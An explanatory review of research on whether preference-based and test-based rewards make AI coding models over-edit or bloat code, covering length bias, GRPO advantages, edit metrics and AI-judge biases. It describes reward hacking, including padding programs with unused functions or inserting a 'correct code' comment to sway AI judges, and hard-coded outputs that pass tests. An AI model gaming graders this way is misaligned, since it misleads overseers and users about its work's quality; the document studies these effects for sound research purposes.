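# Test-based and preference-based rewards as causes of code bloat in AI coding models

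## The two kinds of reward and the meaning of code bloat

Code bloat is code that a task did not need. A language model can produce it when writing a program from scratch, or when fixing one fault in an existing program and changing much else. Companies train coding models partly with preference-based rewards, which favor the answers people like better, and partly with test-based rewards, which depend on whether the code passes its tests. Preference-based rewards are prone to length bias, the tendency to rate longer answers higher even when they are no better. It is less clear whether test-based rewards avoid this bias or cause bloat of their own.

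*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a Python function with an off-by-one error in a boundary, which could be fixed by changing one line. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fixed the error too, but it deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new lines checked the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. Both patches pass the same five tests, so the tests did not require the extra code. The researchers then ran the same input through 20 leading models. Among models whose five attempts all passed, the median patch inserted between 2 and 60 lines, depending on the model.

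The 60 lines may be good code, since a careful programmer might well check inputs. But a reviewer now has to work out what changed and whether it is safe, and some of the new code may alter behaviour that no test covers. Zhu and colleagues use "over-editing" for repairs like this, which are correct but change more of the existing code than the task requires.

### How the two rewards work

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text and code. It can then continue a program but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on examples of good answers so that it produces similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a procedure gives each one a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.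 The reward does not identify what made an answer good, so training strengthens any feature that tends to accompany high scores, including features the developers did not intend.

A preference reward scores an answer by how much people, or AI judges standing in for them, like it. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same request, each pair labeled with the better answer, and train a second network, the reward model, to give that answer the higher score. In a common version, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores, so an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred. Once trained, the reward model can score answers that no person has read. If the judges tended to pick longer answers, it can learn to give longer answers higher scores.

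Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the ranked pairs. It makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this training.

DPO works with any ranking, whether it comes from people or a program. In the code repair experiments, a program did the ranking. Zhu and colleagues took repairs that passed the tests and preferred the smallest edit to the largest. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) ranked passing and failing repairs by a combination of the test result and a score for the quality of the edit. These experiments are therefore evidence about DPO as a training method, but poor evidence about what human judges like.

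A test reward comes from running the code. In its simplest form, it is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it fails any. Zhan and colleagues call reinforcement learning on such scores the dominant approach to training code models after pretraining. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each sampled answer against the others for the same task.

On the off-by-one function, the one-line patch and the 60-line patch would both earn a reward of 1. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), a set of repair tasks built to measure unnecessary edits, is based on the broader observation that when tests alone decide the score, a targeted fix scores no higher than a complete rewrite, or even a program with hard-coded expected outputs. A model that fixes one of three bugs also scores the same as a model that fixes none.

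The length of an answer can directly affect a preference reward, which depends on the whole text, but not a test reward, which depends on how the program behaves when it runs. Code can still grow under test rewards if larger patches happen to pass more often, because training that reinforces passing patches will then reinforce large ones too.

### Long answers, long programs and broad edits

People who call a coding model verbose may mean that it explains or reasons at length, that it writes long programs, or that it changes too much of an existing program. A model can become more verbose in one of these senses and less in another. Zhan and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with an edit-aware reward, meaning a test reward with an added term for the size or necessity of the change. Before this training, the model reasoned for about 2,500 tokens per repair task and edited 13.7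 lines on average. Afterwards it reasoned for about 4,100 tokens, practically up to the limit they had set, and edited 3.0 lines. Long reasoning takes time and money, but it doesn't add code to the program.

Long code written from scratch stays in the program, but it is hard to judge as bloat because there is no original code to preserve and seldom an agreed shortest solution. Sixty lines of input checks in a new function might be padding or a sensible precaution, depending on where the data come from and what the user left unspecified.

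When the task is to change existing code, researchers can know the answer beforehand by introducing the error themselves. Zhu and colleagues took 400 correct solutions from BigCodeBench, a public collection of Python tasks with tests. They altered one or two details in each, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", and kept the altered program only if it failed its tests. Undoing the alteration gives the minimal fix, the smallest known change that makes the program correct. Half of these fixes change a single token, and none touches more than two lines.

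*Precise Debugging Benchmark* follows a similar plan with bugs that language models wrote. Its largest set has 5,751 programs with up to four one-line bugs each, all of which make the tests fail. For its bugs of several lines, the builders tried undoing only part of the damage and threw out cases where that was enough to pass, because otherwise the recorded fix would have been larger than necessary. (For the longest bugs they tried only single-line repairs, so a few recorded fixes may still be too large.)

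For this reason, most of the controlled evidence on code bloat concerns over-editing. The evidence is also narrow. Zhu and colleagues use functions that average about ten executable lines, and they leave out open-ended writing, restructuring and new features, where the user may want a broad change. A training method that enlarges repairs may also lengthen new programs, but that needs separate evidence.

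### Measuring an edit

Excess edit distance is how much more of the original code a model's patch changes than the minimal fix does, as a share of the code's length. Zhu and colleagues remove comments and formatting, count the tokens that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, and divide by the length of the longer version. They do this for the model's patch and for the minimal fix, both against the broken program, and subtract:

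excess edit distance = d(model's patch, broken program) − d(minimal fix, broken program)

Suppose the broken function has 100 tokens, which is close to the median in their set, and the minimal fix replaces one of them, for a distance of 1/100, or 0.01. A model replaces the same token and adds 25 more. Its patch differs from the broken function by 26 tokens, and the longer version has 125, so the distance is 26/125, or 0.208. The model's score is the excess over the minimal fix, 0.208 − 0.01 = 0.198. A score of zero means the patch is as small as the minimal fix, and a slightly negative score means it is smaller.

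Added cognitive complexity is meant to catch patches that are short but hard to follow. Cognitive complexity, which G. Ann Campbell defined in a white paper for the software company SonarSource, adds a point for each loop or branch and a further point for each level of nesting around it. Zhu and colleagues compute it for the model's version and subtract the value for the minimal fix. For example, a correct function that consists of one loop scores 1. If the model adds a check before the loop and another inside it, the first adds one point and the second adds two, one for the branch and one for its nesting. The model's version then scores 4, so its added complexity is 3.

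Both figures normally cover only the repairs that pass, which is reasonable because a one-line patch that fails is not a success. But a model that solves only a few easy cases can appear to make small edits, so edit size should be read alongside the pass rate.

Edit precision is the share of the lines a model edited that were needed for the repair. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* introduced the version that Zhan and colleagues later built into a reward. For each bug, a scoring program combines the model's edit at that spot with the correct fixes for all the other bugs and runs the tests. If they pass, it searches for the smallest part of the edit that still passes and counts those lines as needed. For example, if the code has one bug with a one-line fix, and a model edits ten lines of which only one is needed for the fix, its edit precision is 10%.

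The builders wanted to discourage rewriting without requiring the shortest possible fix, so the measure tolerates a few extra lines per bug (two, in the set of one-line bugs). A model that repairs the same bug with three edited lines, all necessary, scores 100%. A fix with five necessary lines gets credit for three and scores 60%. A companion measure, recall, is the share of the bugs that the model repaired.

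Edit precision and excess edit distance can make the same patch look quite different. If a 200-token function needs a one-token fix, and a model makes the fix but also adds a needless ten-token line, the excess edit distance is about 0.05, which looks negligible. But the edit precision is 50%, because one of the two edited lines was unnecessary.

The no-change rate is the share of correct programs that a model leaves unchanged when asked to repair them. Zhan and colleagues measured it on 1,512 programs. They also counted how many of the returned programs failed their tests, since a needless edit may break working code.

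*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents, which are models that can search a project's files and run commands. Its 200 tasks are bug reports from real projects where the bug has already been fixed. An agent that edits the program in 80 of the tasks has a no-change rate of 120/200, or 60%. Edits to tests, comments and documentation do not count as changes.

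Rates from these two sets are not comparable. The standard prompt in Zhan and colleagues' test states that the code contains bugs, so a model has to go against its instructions to succeed, whereas an agent with a stale bug report can find the fix in the project's history. A model that never edited anything would score 100% on both, which is another reason to consider the repair rate too.

### Whether developers agree with the measures

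A low score is useful only if it corresponds to something developers care about. Zhu and colleagues asked three developers with five to ten years of experience to compare 100 pairs of patches, without revealing which models had written the patches. Both patches in a pair repaired the same program and passed the same tests. When a majority found one patch easier to review, that patch had the lower excess edit distance in 94.8% of cases. It had the lower added cognitive complexity in 72.7%, even after the researchers excluded pairs with equal complexity. When the developers judged which patch was more faithful to the original code, the figures were 96.9% and 69.2%.

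Random guessing would agree with the developers about half the time, so complexity is a rough guide and excess edit distance is a good one. The study is small and the developers knew the researchers, but their judgements were fairly consistent, with all three giving the same answer about ease of review on 77 of the 100 pairs.

A large excess edit distance does not always mean that a repair contains unnecessary edits. One annotator read 100 passing repairs with high excess edit distance and found unnecessary edits in 79, legitimate alternative fixes in 17, and four unclear cases. For edit precision, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports a rank correlation of 0.72 (1.0 would be perfect agreement) with the ratings of experienced Python programmers, who scored patches from 1 to 5 for how targeted they were. That correlation is respectable for averages over many patches but too weak to judge a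 single patch reliably.

These developers judged patches as they stood, but the smaller edit can turn out worse as a project keeps changing. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes such a case in parse\_crontab, a Python project that an agent had to bring up to Python 3. The project's own developer had added a definition that kept an old name working throughout the module, while the agent rewrote only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed. Later commits relied on the developer's definition, and when the agent took on a further task on top of its own earlier edit, 8 of 10 tests failed, in code unrelated to the task. The agent succeeded when it started from the developer's version.

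The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because the people who wrote those later commits could see the developer's version. It does show that the idea of a minimal fix is safest when a researcher has damaged a correct program, since restoring the original is enough. The smallest patch that passes the current tests may be too small if the change has to support later work.

### Four possible answers

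Test rewards could affect the size of code in three ways. They might remove the length bias, because padding does not increase a reward based only on behaviour. Models trained on tests should then make smaller changes than models trained on preferences. Test rewards might instead have no consistent effect on size, so that edits stay as large as the model's earlier training made them, or drift up and down. Or they might make edits larger, because a model that rewrites half a function is more likely to change the faulty part. Edits would then grow as training on tests proceeds.

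The cause may instead be the choice of training tasks, as Gloaguen and colleagues suspect. They argue that most tasks in reinforcement learning for code require a change, so models get little practice in deciding that none is needed. This explanation is hard to separate from the test-based one in an ordinary training run, which combines a pass-or-fail score with tasks that always contain a bug. Separating them takes experiments that vary the reward but keep the tasks the same, or that add correct programs to the tasks without changing the reward for repairing broken ones.

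## How preference rewards come to favour length, and whether this holds for code

A preference reward acquires a length bias in three stages. Judges pick the longer answer slightly more often, the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and reinforcement learning amplifies the effect. Researchers have measured each stage for ordinary prose. Code may be different because people comparing programs may care about other things, and because answers to coding questions usually mix code with explanation.

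### From a slight preference to a long answer

The best-known measurements come from *A Long Way to Go* (2023), for which Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of ranked answers. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack consists of technical questions from the Stack Exchange sites, where the answer with more upvotes ranks higher. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies to each message, one of them under a prompt designed to make it worse. The longer answer ranked higher in 56% of the WebGPT pairs, 60% of the Stack pairs and 63% of the RLCD pairs, so always choosing the longer answer would do only a little better than chance.

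The reward model turns these choices into scores, normally using the Bradley–Terry model, the formula given in the previous section. Suppose the answers differed only in length and the longer one won 55.7% of the time, the rate in WebGPT. The best-fitting scores would then put the longer answer ahead by ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23 points.

Reinforcement learning can turn this small lead into a large change in behaviour. Singhal and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual algorithm, with a penalty that grows as the model departs from its starting point. If such training ran to its theoretical optimum, it would multiply the odds of the long answer by e^(lead/penalty weight). With their weight of 0.04, a lead of 0.23 multiplies the odds by about 300. A model that began by writing the long and the short answer equally often would end up writing the long one more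 than 99% of the time, although the raters preferred it only 56% of the time. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the answers did grow in all three settings:

| Data | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Mean length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
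| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The last column comes from comparing answers of similar length before and after training. On WebGPT, almost none of the improvement in reward remained in this comparison. On Stack, about half remained, partly because the answers were already near the length limit and had little room to grow.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, 1 − |length/target − 1|. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, against 58% for ordinary preference training. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. Any length bias in the judges cannot fully explain these results, because when the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the judges liked it no better than an ordinary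 answer on WebGPT and hardly better on RLCD.

In the table, WebGPT's raters had the weakest preference for longer answers, but its reward model's scores correlated most strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues followed the reward models through training and found that they continued to have low confidence on most pairs. Where their confidence was high, they mostly scored the longer answer higher, even when this was wrong. The WebGPT reward model correctly predicted only 61.5% of the choices in a held-out set, compared with 70% for Stack. A reward model seems to rely on length most when it can learn little else from the comparisons. A set of coding comparisons could therefore produce a strong length bias even if the developers who made them had only a slight one.

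### Corrections and their side effects

One remedy is to discard comparisons until longer and shorter answers win equally often. This worked well on Stack, the closest of the three datasets to coding. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training. AI judges preferred them to the answers from ordinary preference training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, though, the reward model trained on the balanced data was barely better than guessing, and on RLCD the correlation hardly changed. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the Stack data may have contained other features that were easy to learn once length no longer predicted which answer won.

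Another early remedy was to combine several reward models so that no single model's errors could dominate. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such ensembles reduced reward hacking, in which training raises the score by exploiting errors in the reward. They worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs, but did not eliminate the problem because all the members had similar error patterns. Length bias is plausibly one of these shared errors, since every member learns from the same lopsided comparisons.

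Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from answer length alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and more slowly between 100 and 200. Beyond 200, the relation was indistinguishable from noise. They used conversational data with fairly short answers, so the exact thresholds may not hold elsewhere. But many coding answers are much longer than 200 tokens, so an extra line of code may not raise the score as much as an extra sentence in a short reply.

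Their correction trains the reward model to predict people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. Before the correction, the larger of their two reward models matched people's choices 80% of the time when people preferred the longer answer, but only 59% when they preferred the shorter one. The correction changed these figures to 71% and 67%. Overall accuracy fell by about two percentage points, as expected when people choose the longer answer in most pairs. When the researchers used the corrected scores to rank pairs for DPO, the trained model's answers shrank from 180 tokens to 140 on average, and their length-adjusted win rate improved slightly.

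In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) used rewriting to separate length from content. They took about 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers at other lengths without changing their meaning. In 47% of the pairs, most of the rewrites reversed the reward model's preference. The rate would presumably be lower in an ordinary sample, where the preferred answer isn't always longer. Kim, Oh and Lee then trained reward models on the rewritten pairs, along with pairs of equal length in which one answer had worse content.

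On pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, the original reward model agreed with them only 25% of the time. The corrected one agreed 49% of the time, so it no longer systematically favoured the longer answer in these pairs, but it did no better than chance. Even so, a language model trained on the corrected reward wrote answers about half as long as one trained on the original, and its length-adjusted win rate against a fixed opponent was 37%, compared with 19%.

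Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on a preference reward and subtracted a penalty for every token, which came to four points per 100 tokens at the middle setting. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. In runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change, not preference training itself. The likely explanation is that the reward model also favoured confident answers to some extent, so when longer answers were penalised, sounding confident became an easier way to raise the reward.

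The usual checks can miss this because developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, where the correction has removed the link with length by design. Reinforcement learning then leads the language model to write new answers, on which the corrected reward may have different faults. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed collection can distinguish a real correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overshoots, even if the true quality of every answer in the collection is known. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to rule out these failures. They advise optimizing against the corrected reward and then measuring several features of the resulting answers. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues do this in part, measuring the length and win rate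 of trained models' answers, but those two figures would not reveal a rise in overconfidence.

A model could satisfy a length penalty on coding answers by cutting the explanation and leaving the code as long as before, or by omitting checks that the program needs. The experiments above do not show whether models would do either, because they measured whole answers and not the code inside them.

### What developers and AI judges prefer in code

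The most detailed comparison of human and AI preferences for code is by Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*. Their method, TRACE, measures how often AI judges agree with developers and then estimates which qualities of the code account for the disagreements. They applied it to about 500 comparisons from each of three settings:

- In autocompletion, an extension for the code editor VS Code offered two continuations of the developer's file, and the developer inserted one.
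- In chat, users of the public comparison site Chatbot Arena asked a coding question and voted for one of two answers.
- In instructed editing, developers highlighted some of their code, described the change they wanted and chose between two edited versions.

The 13 judges were seven general-purpose models (including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4), four models trained specifically as judges, and two reward models. All are from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better. The researchers showed each pair to the judges in both orders and, for the main comparison, discarded cases where a judge's answer changed with the order. The highest agreement with the developer was 68% on completions, 67% on chat answers and 56% on edits, compared with 50% for guessing.

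The two reward models are the most relevant here, because preference rewards come from models of this kind. They agreed with developers on 47% and 46% of the edits, which is no better than guessing. Both are small, at 0.4 billion and 2 billion parameters, and a company training a coding model would presumably use a larger one. But the task is also hard for people. On a subset of 30 edits, the majority of other annotators agreed with the original developer's choice only two-thirds of the time. If edit preferences are this hard to predict, a reward model trained on them may well rely on simple cues, as the WebGPT one did.

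To explain the disagreements, Mittal and colleagues drew up about ten criteria for each setting, such as brevity, error handling and clarity. They took some from GPT-4o's suggestions and others from reasons engineers had written for their own choices. They then had GPT-5.1 mark which answer in each pair better met each criterion, and used logistic regression on these marks to estimate how much weight each criterion carried in the developers' choices and in each judge's.

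In chat, GPT-5, GPT-4o, o3-mini and one of the specialized judges gave significantly more weight than developers did to detailed explanations of the code. Mittal and colleagues summarize this as judges preferring longer explanations while people prefer shorter ones. A preference reward based on AI judgments would therefore tend to lengthen the prose around the code more than one based on developers' votes.

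The chat criterion closest to code bloat is "focus and conciseness". An answer does well on it by making only the requested change, and the example of a poor answer begins with a full redesign. No judge's weight on this criterion differed significantly from the developers' weight, and the same was true of brevity and robustness in instructed edits. The data do not show that AI judges consistently favour defensive code more than developers do, although the paper opens with a single edit where the developer chose the less robust version and the AI judge chose the more robust one.

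On edits, Mittal and colleagues found six significant differences between judges and developers, about as many as chance would produce in 130 comparisons (13 judges on ten criteria) at the usual 95% level. The differences were also mixed: two judges gave clarity less weight than developers did, and one gave it more. One of the reward models put extra weight on handling data types and errors, the sort of code that made up much of the 60-line patch in the previous section.

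They nevertheless think that judges tend to undervalue clarity in edits. They suggest that judges check whether an edit makes the requested change correctly and minimally, whereas developers also see it as a chance to improve the code. If so, human preference would enlarge edits more than AI preference would, because the clarity criterion favours comments and descriptive names. The evidence that judges undervalue clarity is better in autocompletion, where five judges gave it too little weight. In one example, the developer chose a completion that spelled out the starting case of a calculation, while five of eight judges chose a shorter one that left it implicit. However, two judges gave more weight than developers did to flexible code that handles many kinds of input, and such code can easily exceed what the task needs.

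TRACE detects only differences between judges and developers, so it would miss a preference for longer code that both groups shared equally. The researchers also told the language-model judges not to let length influence them, which a company using AI judges for training might not do. The results make it unlikely that AI judges prefer long edits much more than developers do, at least when told to ignore length, but they do not establish that either group is neutral.

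### Padding a program for an AI judge

A more direct test is to lengthen a program without changing what it does and see whether the verdict changes. Moon, Hwang and colleagues did this with programming-contest problems in five languages in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025). For each language, they collected 200 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect human-written program, and removed all comments from the programs. An AI judge read the problem and one program and, without running the program, decided whether it was correct.

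The researchers padded programs with functions that were never called. A single unused function had no consistent effect. With Python programs, GPT-4o accepted fewer of both the correct and the incorrect ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted more of both. The researchers suggest that an unexplained function may look thorough but also raise doubts about the code's coherence, and that these effects can cancel out.

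Heavier padding had a clearer effect in the one case tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash judging Python. Adding eight unused functions made the programs five to six times as long. The judge then accepted 89% of the correct programs, up from 80%, and 53% of the incorrect ones, up from 37%. The increase was not perfectly steady, as the judge accepted fewer incorrect programs with two unused functions than with one. If this judge supplied the reward, a model could score better by padding a program that already worked.

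Length may not be the only reason. The unused functions came from correct solutions to other problems, so they also made the program look more sophisticated. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. Their other experiments suggest that length is neither necessary nor sufficient. Replacing variable names with random 24-letter strings usually made judges more lenient, although it added no lines or logic. Adding a comment that read "correct code" often had a larger effect than either change. It reduced the share of incorrect Python programs that Llama 3.1 70B recognized from 84% to 58%.

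Asking the judge to devise test cases before deciding, but not to run them, helped only a little. Adding one unused function lowered Gemini's accuracy on incorrect programs by 5.2 points with this prompt, compared with 6.7 points with the ordinary one.

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) found that remarks added to the prompt often swayed AI judges choosing between two programs. For example, a note that drew attention to irrelevant qualities lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy on test-writing tasks from 77% to 63%. This is good evidence that text around a program can influence a judge, and it fits with the preference for long explanations in chat. But the paper's verbosity test added a long note justifying one of the programs and left both programs unchanged, so it cannot show whether judges favour the longer of two programs.

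### Whether preferences would make code grow

Large collections of human votes also leave it unclear whether the preference for length extends to code. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 models' coding ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) with the share of their programs that passed tests and with how often they followed an added instruction about the form of the code, such as a maximum line length or a required style of documentation. The ratings, which draw on more than 800,000 votes, correlated best with a mixture of the two. On practical programming tasks, following instructions was the better single predictor by one measure of correlation, and on contest problems passing tests was better.

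This suggests that people value more than working code, but it is little evidence about whether they prefer longer code. Some of the instructions limit the code's complexity, for example by capping the number of branches in a function, while others require additional documentation. LMArena's standard ratings also adjust for style, including length, so they would hide much of any preference for long answers. (The conclusions held without the adjustment, but Zhong and colleagues did not test length as a predictor.) And a correlation across models cannot show why people voted as they did, because a model that follows instructions well may be better in many other ways.

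The effect of human preference on length probably depends on what people are comparing. On Stack Exchange, the longer answer won 60% of the time, but these answers combine code with explanation. Developers inserting code into their own files seem to like it somewhat more explicit than AI judges do. When comparing repairs, the developers in Zhu and colleagues' study nearly always found the smaller edit easier to review, which is not quite the same as preferring it. A reward based on votes for whole chat answers might therefore lengthen explanations and perhaps new programs. A reward based on side-by-side comparisons of edits could make edits smaller, as could DPO on pairs that a program has ranked by size.

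The case that AI-judged preferences would make code grow is somewhat stronger. AI judges give more credit than developers do for detailed explanations, and at least one judge accepted more programs when they contained a lot of useless code. The second finding comes from a single model released in early 2025, and the padding was more extreme than a coding model would normally produce. But the researchers chose the padding in advance, whereas reinforcement learning tries many variations and reinforces those that score well. A judge whose scores are unaffected by most kinds of padding could still make code grow if it rewards one kind that the model can discover.

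## How a test reward treats the size of a change

The unused functions that swayed an AI judge in the previous section would not change a test reward. Whether code grows under such a reward depends on which attempts pass and how the training algorithm turns passes and failures into updates.

### Six patches for the same bug

GRPO draws a group of answers to one task, scores each of them and converts the scores into advantages. The advantage of answer i is

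A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where R_i is the answer's own reward. Training then makes every token of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push.

Suppose a model writes six patches for a one-line bug. Four pass the tests, with 1, 3, 12 and 60 edited lines, and two fail. The mean reward is 4/6, or 0.67, and the standard deviation is √(0.67 × 0.33), or 0.47. Each passing patch gets an advantage of (1 − 0.67)/0.47 = +0.71, and each failing patch gets −1.41. Training reinforces the 60-line patch as strongly as the one-line patch. If all six had passed, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the group would provide no training signal.

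The average edit size can still change. If an update shifts each patch's probability in proportion to its advantage, the average edit grows when the sum of advantage times edited lines is positive and shrinks when it is negative. The four passing patches average 19 lines. If the two failures edited 2 and 8 lines, the sum is 0.71 × 76 − 1.41 × 10, or about +40, and the update favours larger edits. If the failures edited 30 and 50 lines, the sum is about −59, and the update favours smaller edits even though the passing patches are the same. The direction depends on whether passing patches are larger or smaller, on average, than failing patches for the same task.

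GRPO gives rare successes a large advantage. If the 60-line patch were the only one of the six to pass, its advantage would be +2.24, about three times what it was in the original group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) criticizes the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to tasks that nearly every attempt solves or nearly every attempt fails. Dropping the division would reduce the effect here only slightly, since the lone success would still have 2.5 times the advantage of a pass in the original group. So if a model can solve its hardest tasks only by rewriting the function, GRPO will strongly reinforce those rewrites.

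### Groups without a signal

To measure how often the tests distinguish between attempts, Zhan and colleagues took the attempts from one of their training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model and calculated the advantages that different rewards would have produced. With tests alone, 65% of the groups would have had no signal, because all six attempts passed (51% of groups) or all six failed (14%). Before training, the share of groups without a signal was lower, at 43–46% for the two models they checked. This share is likely to rise as a model learns to solve more of its tasks on every attempt.

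In about half of the groups where every attempt got the same test reward, all six attempts returned exactly the same correct fix, so there was no better patch to favour. These made up 33% of all groups. In another 18%, all the attempts passed but the patches differed, and a test reward could not favour the better ones. The 18% is probably too low for ordinary test-based training, because the attempts came from a run with an edit-aware reward, which would have made the patches smaller and more alike.

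The model's habits can still change when a group gives no signal, because updates from other groups change the same weights. Zhan and colleagues include a small penalty in every group for departing from the starting model, but this pulls edits back towards their size before training, which was already well above the minimum.

### Small edits pass slightly more often

A test reward would make edits grow if larger edits passed more often, but the available data show a weak tendency for smaller edits to pass more often. Zhan and colleagues sampled 16 attempts at each training task from their 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models before training, and measured how strongly smaller edits correlated with passing. The average correlation was 0.13 for the smaller model and 0.14 for the larger one. On a task that half the attempts solve, a correlation of 0.13 means that failing edits are on average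 about a quarter of a standard deviation larger than passing ones. Edit size would account for about 2% of the variation in passing.

GRPO also compares attempts at the same task, so this is the relevant correlation, and by the arithmetic above the first updates should shrink edits a little. There is a plausible reason for the sign, which is that every additional line is another chance to make a mistake. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, give an example in which a function should round a number to the nearest integer, and round halves away from zero. The faulty version had the two directions swapped for halves, so exchanging "floor" and "ceil" on two lines would fix it. A model trained on tests alone threw out the whole function and wrote a new one about half as long. The new function rounds 14.5 correctly, but it still rounds −14.5 to −14 instead of −15. (It also illustrates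 why the size of a change is different from the size of a program, since this large edit made the code shorter.)

Yet the pass rate and average edit size of Zhan and colleagues' test-trained model rose and fell together early in training, so they describe the model as learning to pass by editing more. This need not conflict with the correlation, which compares attempts by the same model at the same time. A model can get better at repair for reasons unrelated to edit size while its edits happen to grow.

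The correlation may also change during training. Once a model solves the easy tasks on every attempt, those tasks stop providing a training signal, and the remaining signal comes from harder tasks. If small edits pass more often on easy tasks and rewrites do better on hard ones, training could favour small edits at first and rewrites later. Zhan and colleagues report the correlation only for the untrained models, and as an average over tasks, so their data cannot confirm this. A few very large failed rewrites could also produce a correlation of 0.13 even if, among ordinary patches, the larger ones passed more often.

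### Why edits might grow anyway

A test reward has no penalty for surplus code. This is the simplest explanation for growth, but it explains only why nothing stops edits from growing. Something else must make them grow, particularly if small edits pass the tests slightly more often.

Extra code might serve as insurance. Zhan and colleagues never show the tests to the model, so it has to write a patch without knowing which inputs they use. A check for missing values costs nothing if no test needs it, and it could earn the whole reward if one does. Much of the surplus in real patches is of this sort. Zhu and colleagues collected 530 passing repairs by five leading models that had changed far more than necessary, and had GPT-5.5 sort the surplus into categories. A repair could fall into several at once:

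| What the repair did | Share of repairs |
|---|---|
| Added broad checks or fallbacks | 64% |
| Solved the task again instead of patching it | 63% |
| Changed outputs, side effects or what the function modifies | 35% |
| Added features such as plots or reports | 24% |
| Added backup resources or fixed data | 3% |

These five models went through many kinds of training, so the categories cannot show which kind produced the checks. Some additions, such as a plot that nobody requested, are also unlikely to help pass a hidden test, and changing the output makes failure more likely. When the same researchers asked models to preserve the original code, edits shrank and pass rates rose slightly. If the extra code had been helping models pass, one would expect pass rates to have fallen.

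Adding extra checks as insurance makes most sense when the request is vague and the tests cover cases it does not mention. It makes less sense for the artificial bugs in these experiments, where reversing the inserted change passes every test. Extra checks could help only if the model had missed the bug, and even then a check on the inputs will rarely correct a wrong comparison later in the code.

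Rewriting may instead be a way to avoid looking for the fault. Ke and colleagues believe this happened in their experiments, where the model made large changes to "hit" a correct solution. Their prompt makes this easy, because it includes a full description of the problem and does not ask for a small edit. A model that can solve the problem from the description hardly needs to read the broken code. They also found that after test-based training on Python repairs, a model's pass rate on repairs in Verilog, a language for designing hardware, fell from 57% to 49%. If the model had become better at finding faults in general, some of that skill should have carried over, but the training could also have damaged its knowledge of Verilog.

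Zhan and colleagues, by contrast, prompt for minimal edits and forbid a new solution, and their larger model seems to have found the fault more often after test-based training. The 9-billion-parameter model's reasoning quoted every buggy line on 43% of tasks before this training and 78% afterwards, compared with 71% when the same model was trained with their edit-aware reward. The test-trained model still edited about four times as many lines as the edit-aware one. It could have quoted buggy lines without recognizing the errors in them, since it had begun to quote more code in general. But its repair rate was 19 percentage points higher on tasks where it quoted all the buggy lines, so the quotations probably reflect some understanding. The rewriting explanation fits the 4-billion-parameter model better, since test-based training raised its figure only from 36% to 40%.

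The difficulty of a bug alone does not explain large edits. Zhu and colleagues compared several types of error and found the largest excess edit distance, 0.353, for wrong slice bounds (the positions where a section of a list starts and ends). Models repaired 87% of these, the highest rate among the types associated with over-editing. The researchers suggest that such a bug can look like a sign of missing precautions elsewhere, so models treat the surrounding code as suspect. They describe the models' default as closer to writing a robust solution than to finding the smallest patch. A model could have learned that default in pretraining or from examples of good answers, before any test reward applied.

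The last possibility is that edit size drifts, which can happen even if large edits have no advantage. If most groups provide no signal, and edit size has little to do with passing in the rest, updates made for other reasons can change edit size. Drift should make edit size rise and fall, as it did in Zhan and colleagues' run before edits grew. It might still tend upward, because an edit can hardly be smaller than one line but has almost no upper limit. But drift alone would be a weak explanation if separate experiments with different models and tasks all found growth.

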